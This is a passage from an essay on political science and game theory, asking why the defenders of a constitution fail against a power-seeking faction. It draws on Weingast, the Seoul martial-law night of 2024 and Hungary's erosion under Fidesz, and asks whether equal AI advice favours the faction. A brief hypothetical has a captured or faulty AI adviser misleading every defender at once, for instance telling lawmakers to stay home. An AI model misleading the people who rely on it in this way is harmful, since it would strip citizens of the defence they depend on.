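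Communication often helps people act together, but in theory it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) notes that communication only adds new stable outcomes to a game. The bad outcomes remain stable because players can treat everything the others say as meaningless. If A thinks that B's promises mean nothing, A ignores them, and then B has no reason to choose them carefully. To coordinate, the players need one outcome to stand out to all of them as the obvious choice, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

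### How a ruler splits the groups

So far the ruler has attacked both groups at once. Suppose instead that he attacks only A. He takes 6 from A, loses half of it, gives 1 to B and keeps 2. B now gains 1 by giving in. If both groups resist, B loses 1, and if B resists alone, it gains nothing, because it spends its whole bribe on the protest. So B gives in whatever A does. A expects this and gives in too.

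The ruler gains 2 points this way, compared with the 6 he would get by robbing both groups unopposed, but he faces no danger. This version of the game is worse for the citizens than the first, because even if A and B trust each other completely to resist a joint attack, the ruler can attack just one of them. Cason and Mui find that the game has three stable outcomes when people who care only about their own points play it once. The ruler attacks at least one group in all three.

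In this version, sharing the spoils has given B different aims from A, so B's problem isn't really coordination. Telling B that A is ready to fight will not change its mind.

Weingast answers that B may resist an attack on A today because B could be the victim tomorrow and will want A's help. His example is England. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party that had tried to keep his Catholic brother from the throne, and the rival Tories supported him. The brother became king as James II in 1685 and soon turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. Parliament's Declaration of Rights then listed things a king must not do.

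Cason and Mui point out that a long relationship also helps the ruler, because he can remember who defied him. In their repeated games, leaders went after beneficiaries who had earlier stood up for a victim. A beneficiary willing to help therefore had to worry that it would become the next victim and that the group it had defended would not return the favour. Repetition made leaders divide the groups less often, but they still did so at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels each round, because the leader could no longer tell whom to punish.

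Talking helped more. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which leaders left both groups alone only 7% of the time when the groups could not communicate, but between 25% and 37% of the time when they could exchange non-binding messages about what they meant to do. In standard theory such messages should make no difference, because a selfish beneficiary will take the bribe whatever it promised. They probably helped because some people dislike seeing others robbed so much that they will give up money over it. In the 2012 experiments, a simple private signal of the beneficiary's intentions did more to get the two groups to act together than the whole record of past resistance. Free conversation seems to work better still. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against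 Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when the groups could talk freely instead of using a more restricted exchange.

In the 2007 results, however, people wrote different messages when leaders could read them, and leaders used those messages to choose their victims. These games were played for small sums, so the percentages are a poor guide to how judges or colonels would behave. The direction of the effects seems more likely to carry over, and it suggests that it matters a good deal whether the faction can read the defenders' messages.

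### A constitution as an agreed line

Two groups can also agree in advance on what will count as an attack. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that a constitution helps citizens do this by defining which acts are transgressions. A doesn't have to guess whether B considers a decree outrageous or merely unwise, because both know which line the ruler has crossed and each can expect the other to treat the crossing as the signal to resist. Weingast calls a limit self-enforcing when a ruler keeps to it because he expects to lose his position if he breaks it.

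To do this job, a line needs to be visible to everybody more than it needs to be wise. The date a president's term ends is an excellent line because anyone can check whether it has passed. "The executive shall not abuse its emergency powers" is a poor one because A and B can both accept it and still disagree about every actual case. A faction that erodes a constitution in small steps exploits this weakness. When Fidesz lowered the retirement age for Hungarian judges, there was no single moment when every opponent could be confident that all the others saw a breach.

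Hadfield and Weingast (2014) develop the idea into a general account of law in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. They argue that most theories assume either a government strong enough to punish lawbreakers or people who are naturally inclined to obey. Neither assumption explains how a society without such a government gets law, and neither is much use when the government itself breaks the law. Their account starts with ordinary people who can punish a wrongdoer only by ceasing to cooperate with him and damaging his reputation. These punishments work if enough people use them against the same conduct, so people need a shared public standard of what deserves punishment and an institution to interpret it.

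An earlier version of their model has two buyers and a seller who can cheat them. A boycott hurts the seller only if both buyers join it, but each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating. Neither will keep boycotting over the other's complaints unless their common standard of cheating also covers enough of her own. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that such a system can last only if its rules are, among other things, clear, stable, open and universal. People usually admire these qualities for their fairness, but in this model they also keep the buyers willing to join boycotts.

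A faction can therefore avoid punishment by making the standard unclear or capturing the institution that interprets it, without having to defeat the people who would punish it. A constitutional court full of the government's allies can still issue rulings, but A and B will no longer both treat a ruling as the signal to act.

Writing a limit into a constitution is also easier than making it last. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. Some of them were presumably replaced lawfully by better ones, so the figure doesn't measure usurpation.

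### Divided authority

Even if each defender is willing to do its share, trusts the others, and recognises the same breach, they may still fail, because each can lawfully do only part of what stopping the faction requires. A newspaper can reveal a secret order but can't cancel it. A court can cancel the order but relies on officials to obey the ruling. A legislature can remove a president, but only if it can meet.

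Holding President Richard Nixon to account for Watergate took nearly every kind of defender. Reporters kept the story in the news, a Senate committee discovered that Nixon had been recording his conversations, and a special prosecutor demanded the tapes. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand them over. A House committee approved articles of impeachment within days, and he resigned in August. None of these defenders could have done another's work, however well they understood what had to happen.

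When the parts form a chain like this, small risks compound. If four bodies must all act, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. A faction needs to stop only one of them, and it can choose whichever is easiest to stop.

The Supreme Court was at the weak end of such a chain in 1832, when it held that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land and had wrongly imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester. Georgia ignored the decision. The Court had finished its term and could take no further step until the next one, and President Andrew Jackson, who sympathised with Georgia, did nothing to help. Worcester stayed in prison until the following January, when the governor released him after he had given up his case. The judges knew what the law required and had said so publicly, but they had no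 one to enforce it.

Legislators in Peru had an equally good legal position in April 1992. After Fujimori's troops closed the Congress building, members met elsewhere, declared the presidency vacant and swore in a vice-president, Máximo San Román, as president at the Lima bar association. San Román had a strong legal claim to the office, but the army and the ministries kept taking orders from Fujimori.

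A court ruling is often stronger than these cases suggest, because officials can choose whom to obey. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) models that choice. A government announces that it intends to break the constitution, and officials decide whether to help. The government then sees how many have complied, and either goes ahead or returns to legality. It can punish those who refused only if it goes ahead, because under a return to legality the law protects anyone who disobeyed an unlawful order.

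An official therefore has to guess whether legality will return. Suppose that, on a scale of harm to her, punishment for refusing counts as 10 and guilt for taking part counts as 4, and that she will be punished only if the government persists. She should refuse if she thinks the chance of a return to legality is more than 60%, since the expected harm from punishment is then below 4. Every refusal makes the unlawful policy harder to carry out and a return to legality more likely, so both the belief that legality will return and the belief that it won't can be self-fulfilling. Naqvi and colleagues conclude that constitutions hold best in countries where people already expect them to last.

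One of their illustrations is the January 2017 order that barred citizens of seven countries from entering the United States. Courts blocked it, and the government gave way instead of taking that version to the Supreme Court. The example looks weaker now, because the Court upheld a later version in June 2018. Their model also assumes that everyone can clearly see a violation, and they acknowledge that it leaves out slow, legally ambiguous violations. Within those limits, it shows that part of what looks like divided authority is a coordination problem among officials. Judges can't enforce the ruling, but they can give thousands of officials the same public reason to think that refusing to carry out the order will be safe.

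The rest of the defenders' failure comes from a real lack of power. Advice can help a court decide which order to issue and whom to address it to, and it may uncover a forgotten procedure that lets a legislature meet somewhere else, but it could not have given San Román an army.

### Conflicting aims

When James Madison defended the American Constitution in *The Federalist 51* (1788), he assumed that officials would want to protect the powers of their own institution. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, and he expected members of Congress to resist a president who tried to take its powers.

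The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that political parties upset this design almost at once. A legislator's career, friends and beliefs depend mostly on a party. Legislators may therefore welcome a stronger president from their own party, even if Congress loses power, and will fiercely resist a president from the other party, even one who is acting lawfully. So the checks Madison described work differently depending on whether one party controls both branches. Levinson and Pildes think Americans were slow to notice this because, for much of the twentieth century, both parties were loose, ideologically mixed coalitions whose members often voted with the other side.

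On this view, the institutions that could stop a president shouldn't count as separate defenders if the same party runs them all. One remedy is to give power to people who want to use it, such as the opposition. Germany's constitution, for instance, lets a quarter of the members of parliament force an inquiry, so the governing majority can't prevent one. Levinson and Pildes are interested in bringing similar opposition rights to the United States.

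Voters could in principle make up for legislators' loyalty by voting them out. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked about 1,700 American voters to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Each profile gave the candidate's party, personal background and policies. Some candidates also took a position that violated a democratic principle, such as ignoring the rulings of judges appointed by the other party, prosecuting journalists who would not reveal their sources, or closing polling stations in areas that supported the opposition. Because Graham and Svolik varied these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected a candidate's share of the vote.

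Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7% of the vote on average. The loss fell to 3.5% in pairings that resembled real elections, where each party's candidate had the policies one would expect. About 13% of respondents would switch to the other party's candidate if their own party's candidate took such a position. Democrats and Republicans were equally prone to punish the other party's candidates more than their own.

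The experiment isolates the effect of conflicting aims better than almost any historical event could. Most partisans preferred their own side even though respondents faced no penalty for choosing the more democratic candidate, did not need to guess what anyone else would do, and had a voter's full authority.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in a special election in Montana in May 2017, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so the two could compare those ballots with the ones cast on election day. The assault seems to have lost him votes mainly in politically moderate areas, and he still won the election.

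One could read the 3.5% less gloomily than they do. A penalty of that size would decide many close elections, and Bolsonaro lost by less in 2022. Respondents were also judging a single line in a profile, and might react far more strongly to soldiers in the parliament building. But Peru suggests that such a reaction is not assured. After Fujimori closed Congress, polls in Lima put his approval at about 80%. San Román had no army, and most of the people he might have called on were glad to see Congress go.

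Later studies support the main finding but complicate the explanation. Svolik and three colleagues ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023). They found the most tolerance for undemocratic candidates among supporters of the illiberal right and people with little interest in politics, so the two sides are not equally forgiving everywhere. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan questions whether voters knowingly trade democracy away at all. In his experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, people tended to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it served policies they liked, and lawful behaviour as undemocratic when it served policies they disliked. In *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (2025), Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen report that some Polish voters have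 a less liberal idea of democracy to begin with and forgave violations more readily, while voters with a firmly liberal idea punished even their own party.

If Krishnarajan is right that party loyalty affects what people see, the agreed line is less likely to work, because Weingast's groups need to see the same breach at the same moment. Better information would help the Polish voter who has never considered why courts should be independent, but it would probably do less for someone who understands the principle and finds a reason why this case is different.

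### Telling them apart in practice

Real failures usually involve more than one of these obstacles, and people have an interest in misdescribing their own. A senator who says he would vote to remove the president if twenty colleagues joined him is describing a coordination problem. He may be telling the truth, or he may be content with the president and want a respectable excuse for not acting. The only way to find out is to get twenty colleagues to commit and see whether he votes with them.

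Defenders also waste effort when they mistake one obstacle for another. Fundraising letters won't help officials who are waiting to see whether anyone else refuses an order, and a public pledge won't help if its signatories have no power to act on it.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Is information alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Rewards for those who contribute, a smaller group, or a much lower cost | No. It may show people how little they gain by contributing |
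| Coordination | Good reason to expect that enough others will act, usually around a line everyone recognises | Often, if it is public and people believe it. Private knowledge may change nothing |
| Divided authority | New powers, or willing bodies that hold the missing ones | Only if a body has a power it doesn't know about, or officials need a public reason to refuse |
| Conflicting aims | A change in what people want, or a transfer of power to someone who wants to use it | Seldom. It helps people who have honestly misread the breach |

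## When separate defenders are enough, and when they fall one by one

These obstacles would matter much less if any one defender could stop the faction alone. A general who can keep his troops in barracks doesn't need a court or a party to agree with him first. Many writers on constitutions have treated the division of the defenders as a strength because the faction would have to beat all of them.

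### Division as a safety device

Madison took this view in *Federalist 51*. He relied on officials to defend their own branch of government, but he also saw a "double security" in American federalism. The people divide power between the states and the national government, and each then divides its share among separate departments. A president who dominated Congress would still have to deal with the states.

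The political scientist Martin Landau put the idea in engineering terms in a 1969 article for the *Public Administration Review*. He had been on an airliner with a damaged rudder, and the pilot told him afterwards that the danger had been smaller than it seemed, because other parts of the plane could do some of the rudder's work. Landau argued that overlap between government agencies, which reformers at the time usually regarded as waste, makes a government reliable, as it does an aircraft. He counted the separation of powers and judicial review among the American constitution's safety features. *Redundancy* here means that several defenders could each stop the faction alone, so if one fails, another can still stop it.

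Whether a country has such redundancy depends on how the defenders' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished two extremes. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. His example was an island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several missile-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. Many real cases fall between these extremes, and Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, extends the theory to them.

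The same people can be in either position. If a coup needs the army, the navy and the air force, a firm refusal by any one of them may stop it. Removing a president by impeachment usually needs a majority in one chamber, a larger majority in another and officials who respect the result, so it fails if any one of these is missing.

Best-shot situations tempt defenders to leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free ride most when the strongest contributor decides the outcome and least when the weakest does, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A battery commander can hope that somebody else will hit the missile, while an islander who neglects his wall floods himself. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on redundancy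 for taking each agency's behaviour as given and ignoring this temptation.

Each defender is tempted to wait for another to act, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each values the constitution's survival at 10 and loses 2 by acting, and that one defender acting is certain to save it. If all the defenders reason alike, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when the probability that nobody else acts is 0.2. With two defenders, each waits with probability 0.2, so both wait with probability 0.04. With five, each waits with probability 0.67, because 0.67<sup>4</sup> is about 0.2, and all five wait with probability 0.13. Adding three defenders therefore makes it more likely that nobody acts. Defenders escape the dilemma when one of them is obviously the right person to act, such as a commander who receives an unlawful order.

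### The arithmetic of five defenders

Free riding aside, suppose each of five defenders has a 50% chance of acting effectively, whatever the others do, and that good AI advice raises this chance to 70%. The constitution's chance of surviving then depends heavily on how many of the five must succeed.

| Defenders needed | Without AI, 0.5 each | With AI, 0.7 each | With one shared adviser that fails all five together 10% of the time |
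|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| Any three | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If any one of the five defenders is enough, the constitution falls only when all five fail, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup> without AI and 1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup> with it. Survival was already likely without AI, so advice adds little to it, but the risk of losing the constitution falls from about 3% to about 0.25%, which would matter to a country facing repeated attempts. If all five must succeed, advice multiplies their chance by more than five, but they still usually lose. Advice helps most between these extremes. For example, it raises the chance of survival by 34 percentage points if three must succeed.

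All this assumes that only the defenders improve. If the faction uses its own advice to push each defender's chance back to 0.5, the defenders have gained nothing. If it pushes the chance to 0.4, a constitution that needs three defenders survives with probability 0.32 instead of 0.50, while one that needs only one still survives with probability 0.92. Redundancy therefore also protects a country that has misjudged which side AI will help more.

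### When everyone asks the same adviser

In the last column of the table, the defenders no longer fail independently. All five rely on the same AI system, which misleads them all one time in ten. By accident or because somebody has captured it, the system might wrongly tell them that a decree is lawful, or advise each of them to wait until the situation is clearer. If all five fail whenever they are misled, a country that needs only one defender survives with probability 0.9 × 0.998, or about 0.90, and would have been safer without AI.

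Joint failures do the most damage where the defenders had the most redundancy to lose. If one of the five defenders is enough, a joint failure rate of 3% cancels the whole benefit of the advice. The rate would have to reach 40% if three are needed, and 81% if all five are. A country whose defenders badly need one another can therefore tolerate a much less reliable shared adviser than one whose defenders already work well alone.

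The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that nobody ever overrules the AI. If each defender kept a 22% chance of acting rightly when the adviser was wrong, the country that needs only one of them would be as safe as it was without AI. The chance of survival also rises, to 0.98, if three defenders use one system, two use another, and the systems fail independently.

Independent failure may be hard to get, though. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of exam-style questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Nobody has measured whether models would also misread a constitutional crisis in similar ways, but defenders shouldn't assume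 that buying from two suppliers gets them independent advice.

### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television at about 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. The cabinet was the first body that could have stopped him, but he gave it almost no chance. He called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several of them later testified that he informed them of his decision without inviting discussion. He told nine other members too late or not at all.

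Under the constitution, the president must end martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly votes to end it. At least 151 lawmakers therefore had to enter the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

By 11 p.m. the leaders of both main parties had opposed the declaration. Lee Jae Myung, who led the opposition, streamed video from his car on the way to the Assembly and asked citizens to come too. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, called the declaration wrong and promised to block it. Police were already closing the gates. They let lawmakers through for about half an hour, then shut everyone out again. Some members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik.

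Meanwhile the martial law command issued a decree that suspended political activity, took control of the media and allowed arrests without a warrant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Broadcasters kept showing the Assembly live. A court later convicted the interior minister of passing on orders to cut off power and water to news organisations, but nobody carried them out that night.

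Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul, refused the special forces' helicopters permission three times because he did not know what the flights were for. This delayed them by about 40 minutes, and they landed shortly before midnight. At about 12.30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. Assembly staff piled furniture against the doors and let off fire extinguishers. Thousands of citizens had gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles.

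At about 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers soon began to withdraw, and Yoon announced at about 4.30 a.m. that he would comply. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded some of the troops, later testified that a superior had ordered him to bring the lawmakers out. Cho had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge that leads to the Assembly.

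Much of this was done separately. Colonel Kim didn't know what Colonel Cho would do, and neither had to consult the broadcasters. The citizens acted more jointly, because Lee's video and the live coverage showed each of them that others were coming. The vote was entirely joint, because it needed a majority and 150 votes would have had no legal effect. So Seoul doesn't fit the best-shot rule very well. The vote was indispensable, and only the lawmakers could hold it. The many people who gained time for it could have replaced one another, so the lawmakers might still have managed to vote if either colonel had obeyed.

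The Constitutional Court described the night similarly when it removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

The defenders had unusual advantages. The constitution drew the sort of line that Weingast recommends, many Koreans remembered military rule, and opposition parties held 192 seats. The plan was also poor. According to an agency report in Al-Ahed News, *Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life Sentence Over Martial Law Attempt*, the judges who later sentenced Yoon noted that he had not planned meticulously and seemed to have limited the use of force. A faction with better advice might have been much harder to stop, so one success against a badly planned self-coup is weak evidence of how separate defenders would do against a well-planned one.

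AI advice would probably also have added little for the defenders. Party leaders understood the remedy and reacted within half an hour. It might have helped junior officers who had minutes to decide whether an order was lawful. But the vote came only two and a half hours after the declaration, so a widely used adviser that told lawmakers to stay at home until the facts were clear could have done great harm.

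The courts acted mostly afterwards. The Constitutional Court found that the decree lacked legal grounds and that Yoon had not followed the required procedure. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027, that prosecutors again want the death penalty, and that Yoon still says he only meant to warn the opposition. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, now final, for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeal court reduced another sentence, originally 30 years, for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext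 for martial law. None of these rulings stopped the soldiers, but they give future officers in Colonel Kim's position better reason to think that refusing will be safe.

### One defender at a time

Yoon had to overcome all the defenders in a single night. A government that erodes a constitution gradually can take on one defender this year and another next year, and if it loses, it can often try again.

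If each of the five defenders has an even chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all five fall in one night is 3%. Suppose the government instead attacks one defender a year, returning to the same one until it gives way. Each defender then lasts two years on average, so the government needs about ten years to disable all five. If AI advice raises each defender's chance of surviving an attack to 70%, each lasts 3.3 years on average, and disabling all five takes nearly 17.

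The government eventually wins in both versions. But with an election every four years, voters get about four chances to remove it instead of two, and those extra chances may be the most valuable thing good advice can provide to a court or newspaper under this kind of pressure. The model leaves out two opposing effects. A government often loses some support when an attack fails, which helps the defenders. But the remaining defenders get weaker as others fall, because a court has less influence when no independent newspaper reports its rulings.

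### Hungary, 2010–2026

Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, took on the defenders of Hungary's constitution roughly one by one. In 2010 the constitutional court struck down a retroactive tax, and parliament responded by taking away the court's power to review most laws on taxes and the budget. Parliament then lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed many senior ones. Both the constitutional court and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled against that measure in 2012, but by then successors held many of the posts, and many of the removed judges took compensation instead of returning.

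A new electoral law followed, and in 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45% of the vote. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Each measure had its own opponents. Judges objected to the retirement age, journalists objected to the media laws, and tens of thousands of people marched for a university that the government was forcing out of the country. No single measure gave everyone a reason to act at the same time.

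The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele explained in *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013) why outsiders also found this hard to judge. Fidesz could defend many of its rules by pointing to a respectable democracy with a similar one. The danger came from how the rules combined, so inspectors who checked them one by one against a list would miss it.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg uses ratings from thousands of experts to score countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find in *Democracy Report 2026* that Hungary's score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest drop among the countries now in decline that had been fairly stable beforehand. They have classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, which means that it holds multiparty elections but does not meet the minimum standards of democracy.

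Fidesz's opponents eventually united. In 2022 six parties ran joint candidates in every district and backed one candidate for prime minister. They got about 34% of the vote, while Fidesz got 54% and kept its two-thirds majority. The government's control over the media and the outbreak of war in Ukraine weeks before the vote both hurt the alliance. But it also stretched from the left to a formerly far-right party, and many voters did not trust it even though the party leaders had agreed to work together.

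Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, broke with the party in February 2024 during a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Opposition voters moved to his party, Tisza, without waiting for the older parties to negotiate. In April 2026 Tisza defeated Fidesz and won more than two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded. Sixteen years of erosion had disabled or weakened most of the other defenders, but enough of the electoral system still worked for voters to act together.

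The size of Magyar's victory matters because Fidesz had put many policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change, and had given its allies long terms in office. Magyar called on the president, Tamás Sulyok, and other officials from Orbán's time to resign. Poland's experience suggests how hard it would have been to undo Fidesz's changes with a smaller majority. Donald Tusk's coalition won there in 2023 but couldn't override the president's vetoes. Nord and colleagues report that parts of the previous government's legacy have been hard to undo and that Polish democracy was still below its 2015 level at the end of 2025. Magyar's government can do far more than Tusk's, but it can also rewrite the constitution without anyone else's votes, as Fidesz could, so Hungary again depends on the restraint of one party.

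### Colombia and Venezuela

Defenders can also hurt themselves by acting together in the wrong way. The political scientist Laura Gamboa argues this in *Resisting Backsliding* (2022), which compares the opponents of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela with those of Álvaro Uribe in Colombia. Both presidents won office around the turn of the century, were popular, and tried to weaken the checks on their power. Chávez succeeded, and Uribe left office in 2010 when his second term ended.

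Gamboa attributes much of the difference to strategy. Chávez's opponents tried to force him out. In April 2002, officers and business leaders removed him for two days, and he used the coup to justify purging the armed forces. A strike that began that December shut down much of the oil industry for about two months. It was impressive collective action, but Chávez used it to justify dismissing some 18,000 oil workers, and the opposition lost one of its strongest positions. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative elections, which left his allies with every seat.

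Uribe's opponents were weaker in Congress and mostly stayed within the rules. They slowed his bills down and recorded the procedural rules his supporters broke. When Uribe sought a referendum to let him run for a third term, the Constitutional Court stopped it in February 2010, partly because of irregularities his opponents had documented. The legislators couldn't defeat the referendum bill and the judges couldn't have investigated it alone, but they stopped it by acting one after the other, with little joint planning.

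A sceptic can reply that other differences between the countries matter more. Chávez had oil revenue and a new constitution that his supporters had written, while Colombia's court was still independent. Gamboa answers that Chávez's opponents also had allies in the courts, the army and the oil company in the early years, and lost them through these gambles. It is difficult to separate the effects of strategy from those of circumstances with only two main cases. But if she is even partly right, an adviser that talked an opposition out of a coup or a boycott could help it a great deal, and a tool that merely made it easier to call a general strike might do harm.

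### How often countries recover

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries where democracy was declining in 2025 and ten that were recovering from a recent decline, which they call U-turns. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since stopped being democracies. That number will probably rise, because eight of the other 13 joined the list only this year or last.

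Older cases give a better idea of how such episodes end. A policy brief from the V-Dem Institute reports that in the last 30 years 42% of the declines that started in democracies led to a breakdown of democracy and then a U-turn that restored it. These made up 54% of all breakdowns, which implies that about 78% of the declines led to breakdown. Out of 100 democracies that began to erode, about 22 avoided breakdown, 42 lost democracy and got it back, and 36 lost it without a U-turn. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) similarly finds that only about one democracy in five averts breakdown once a decline is under way. Nord (2025) gives a more encouraging figure of 102 U-turns in 198 episodes since 1900, but it includes declines in countries that were already autocracies.

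The 78% and the coup figures, in which about half of all attempts fail, are not directly comparable, so they don't show that erosion is the more dangerous method. Researchers count a coup attempt even if it collapses within an hour, but V-Dem counts a decline only when it has become substantial. If a court or a party stops an ambitious president in the first month, the episode never enters V-Dem's data. The two categories also overlap in South Korea, where V-Dem had recorded a decline before Yoon declared martial law.

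Recoveries don't always last either. The brief gives Zambia and the Maldives as recent examples of recovery. By the 2026 report, Zambia had returned to electoral autocracy, and the Maldives' recovery had ended after a new president's government was accused of removing judges and suppressing dissent.

Most of the current U-turns began with an election. Voters removed governments in Brazil, Poland, Botswana and Mauritius, and in Guatemala the winner took office despite repeated attempts to overturn the result. But an election is seldom enough on its own. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarises research on eight reversals, where limits on the executive, mass protest, foreign support and an opposition united with civic groups all seem to have helped. The political scientist Carolina Plescia says in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026* that acting early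 is especially important because damaged institutions are much harder to repair.

People can act early only if they notice the pattern early, and governments work against this by attacking the media and civic groups that would explain it to voters. Nord and colleagues find that 32 of the 44 declining countries have increased media censorship and 30 have stepped up repression of civic groups, while only about half have seriously damaged elections.

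### Designing the steps or recognising the pattern

AI could help a government write measures that are each defensible on their own, and help everyone else see their combined effect. No study has compared these two effects, so any answer has to be based on what each side lacked before AI.

Governments seem to have had enough legal ingenuity without AI. Fidesz wrote a whole constitution and many hundreds of laws within two years, using ordinary lawyers. Better drafting would add little to what the most successful governments could already do, though it would make the work faster and might help a government that is less skilful or lacks a large majority.

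Recognition has been much scarcer. V-Dem's latest list of declining countries includes Croatia, Cambodia and the United Kingdom for the first time, and dates their declines from 2012, 2015 and 2020. Some of the delay is deliberate, because V-Dem's method registers a decline only when small yearly changes add up to something distinguishable from noise. Still, a citizen who relied on it would have learned of Croatia's decline more than a decade late. An AI system can read every bill, appointment and court ruling as it appears and compare the combination with what happened elsewhere, which Scheppele thought checklists did badly.

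A faster monitor would also raise more false alarms. Ten of the 179 countries V-Dem covers joined its list this year, and 135 are not on it. A monitor that caught eight of the ten newcomers and wrongly flagged a tenth of the 135 would give eight correct warnings and about 14 false ones. Governments would point to the false ones, and their supporters would have a good excuse to ignore the rest. A stricter monitor could reduce the false alarms, but its warnings would come later.

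Equal access also lets the government check a measure on the same monitor the defenders use before announcing it, and keep revising until no warning appears. Defenders can't prevent this by improving a monitor that both sides share. They still benefit, because a measure that triggers no warning will often be milder. If the government has to take smaller steps, it needs more of them, and voters get more elections in which to stop it.

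So AI probably improves recognition more than it improves design. Whether this helps the defenders depends on what they do with the warning. In July 2026 the experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch had access to more information about American democracy than almost anyone, and they still disagreed over how to classify it. From the beginning, Hungarian lawyers and journalists publicly described in detail what Fidesz was doing. Most of their readers either already agreed or didn't think a rule about judges' retirement was worth a fight, and the same warning from an AI a year earlier would have met the same response.

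## Does equal advice favour the faction? The argument step by step

Even the Hungarians who understood early what Fidesz was doing took years to find a way to stop it together. The case for thinking that equal AI advice favours a faction generalises from experiences like this. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advice is worth only what its user can act on.
2. A faction can act on advice at once, while the defenders must first agree among themselves.
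3. Stopping the faction takes several defenders acting together.
4. Giving both sides equal advice leaves the defenders' cost of agreeing unchanged.
5. So equal advice shifts the balance towards the faction.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without a further premise, that the faction has something substantial to learn from its adviser. The existing premises explain why the defenders might gain little from theirs, but not why the faction would gain much. If the faction already knew everything its adviser could tell it, it would gain nothing, and the balance would stay the same or even move slightly towards the defenders.

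### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since advice that changes nobody's conduct can't change the outcome. But "act" has to include refusing and holding back. An officer who learns that an order is unlawful can refuse it alone, and an opposition party that learns a boycott will backfire can drop the idea. Defenders usually need less agreement to avoid a mistake than to mount a joint campaign. If mistakes caused much of their trouble, as Gamboa believes they did in Venezuela, good advice could help them a lot even while they stay divided.

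Premise 2 assumes that the faction's inner circle can carry out the advice by itself, which Bolsonaro's could not do. It also assumes that the defenders haven't agreed on a response in advance. South Korea's constitution already allowed a majority of the Assembly to end martial law, so the lawmakers who climbed the fence did not need to negotiate a remedy.

Premise 3 fails wherever one defender could stop the faction alone. Where it holds, how strongly it holds depends on how many officials the faction needs. A faction that needs nine in ten officials to cooperate is much easier to stop than one that needs only two in ten.

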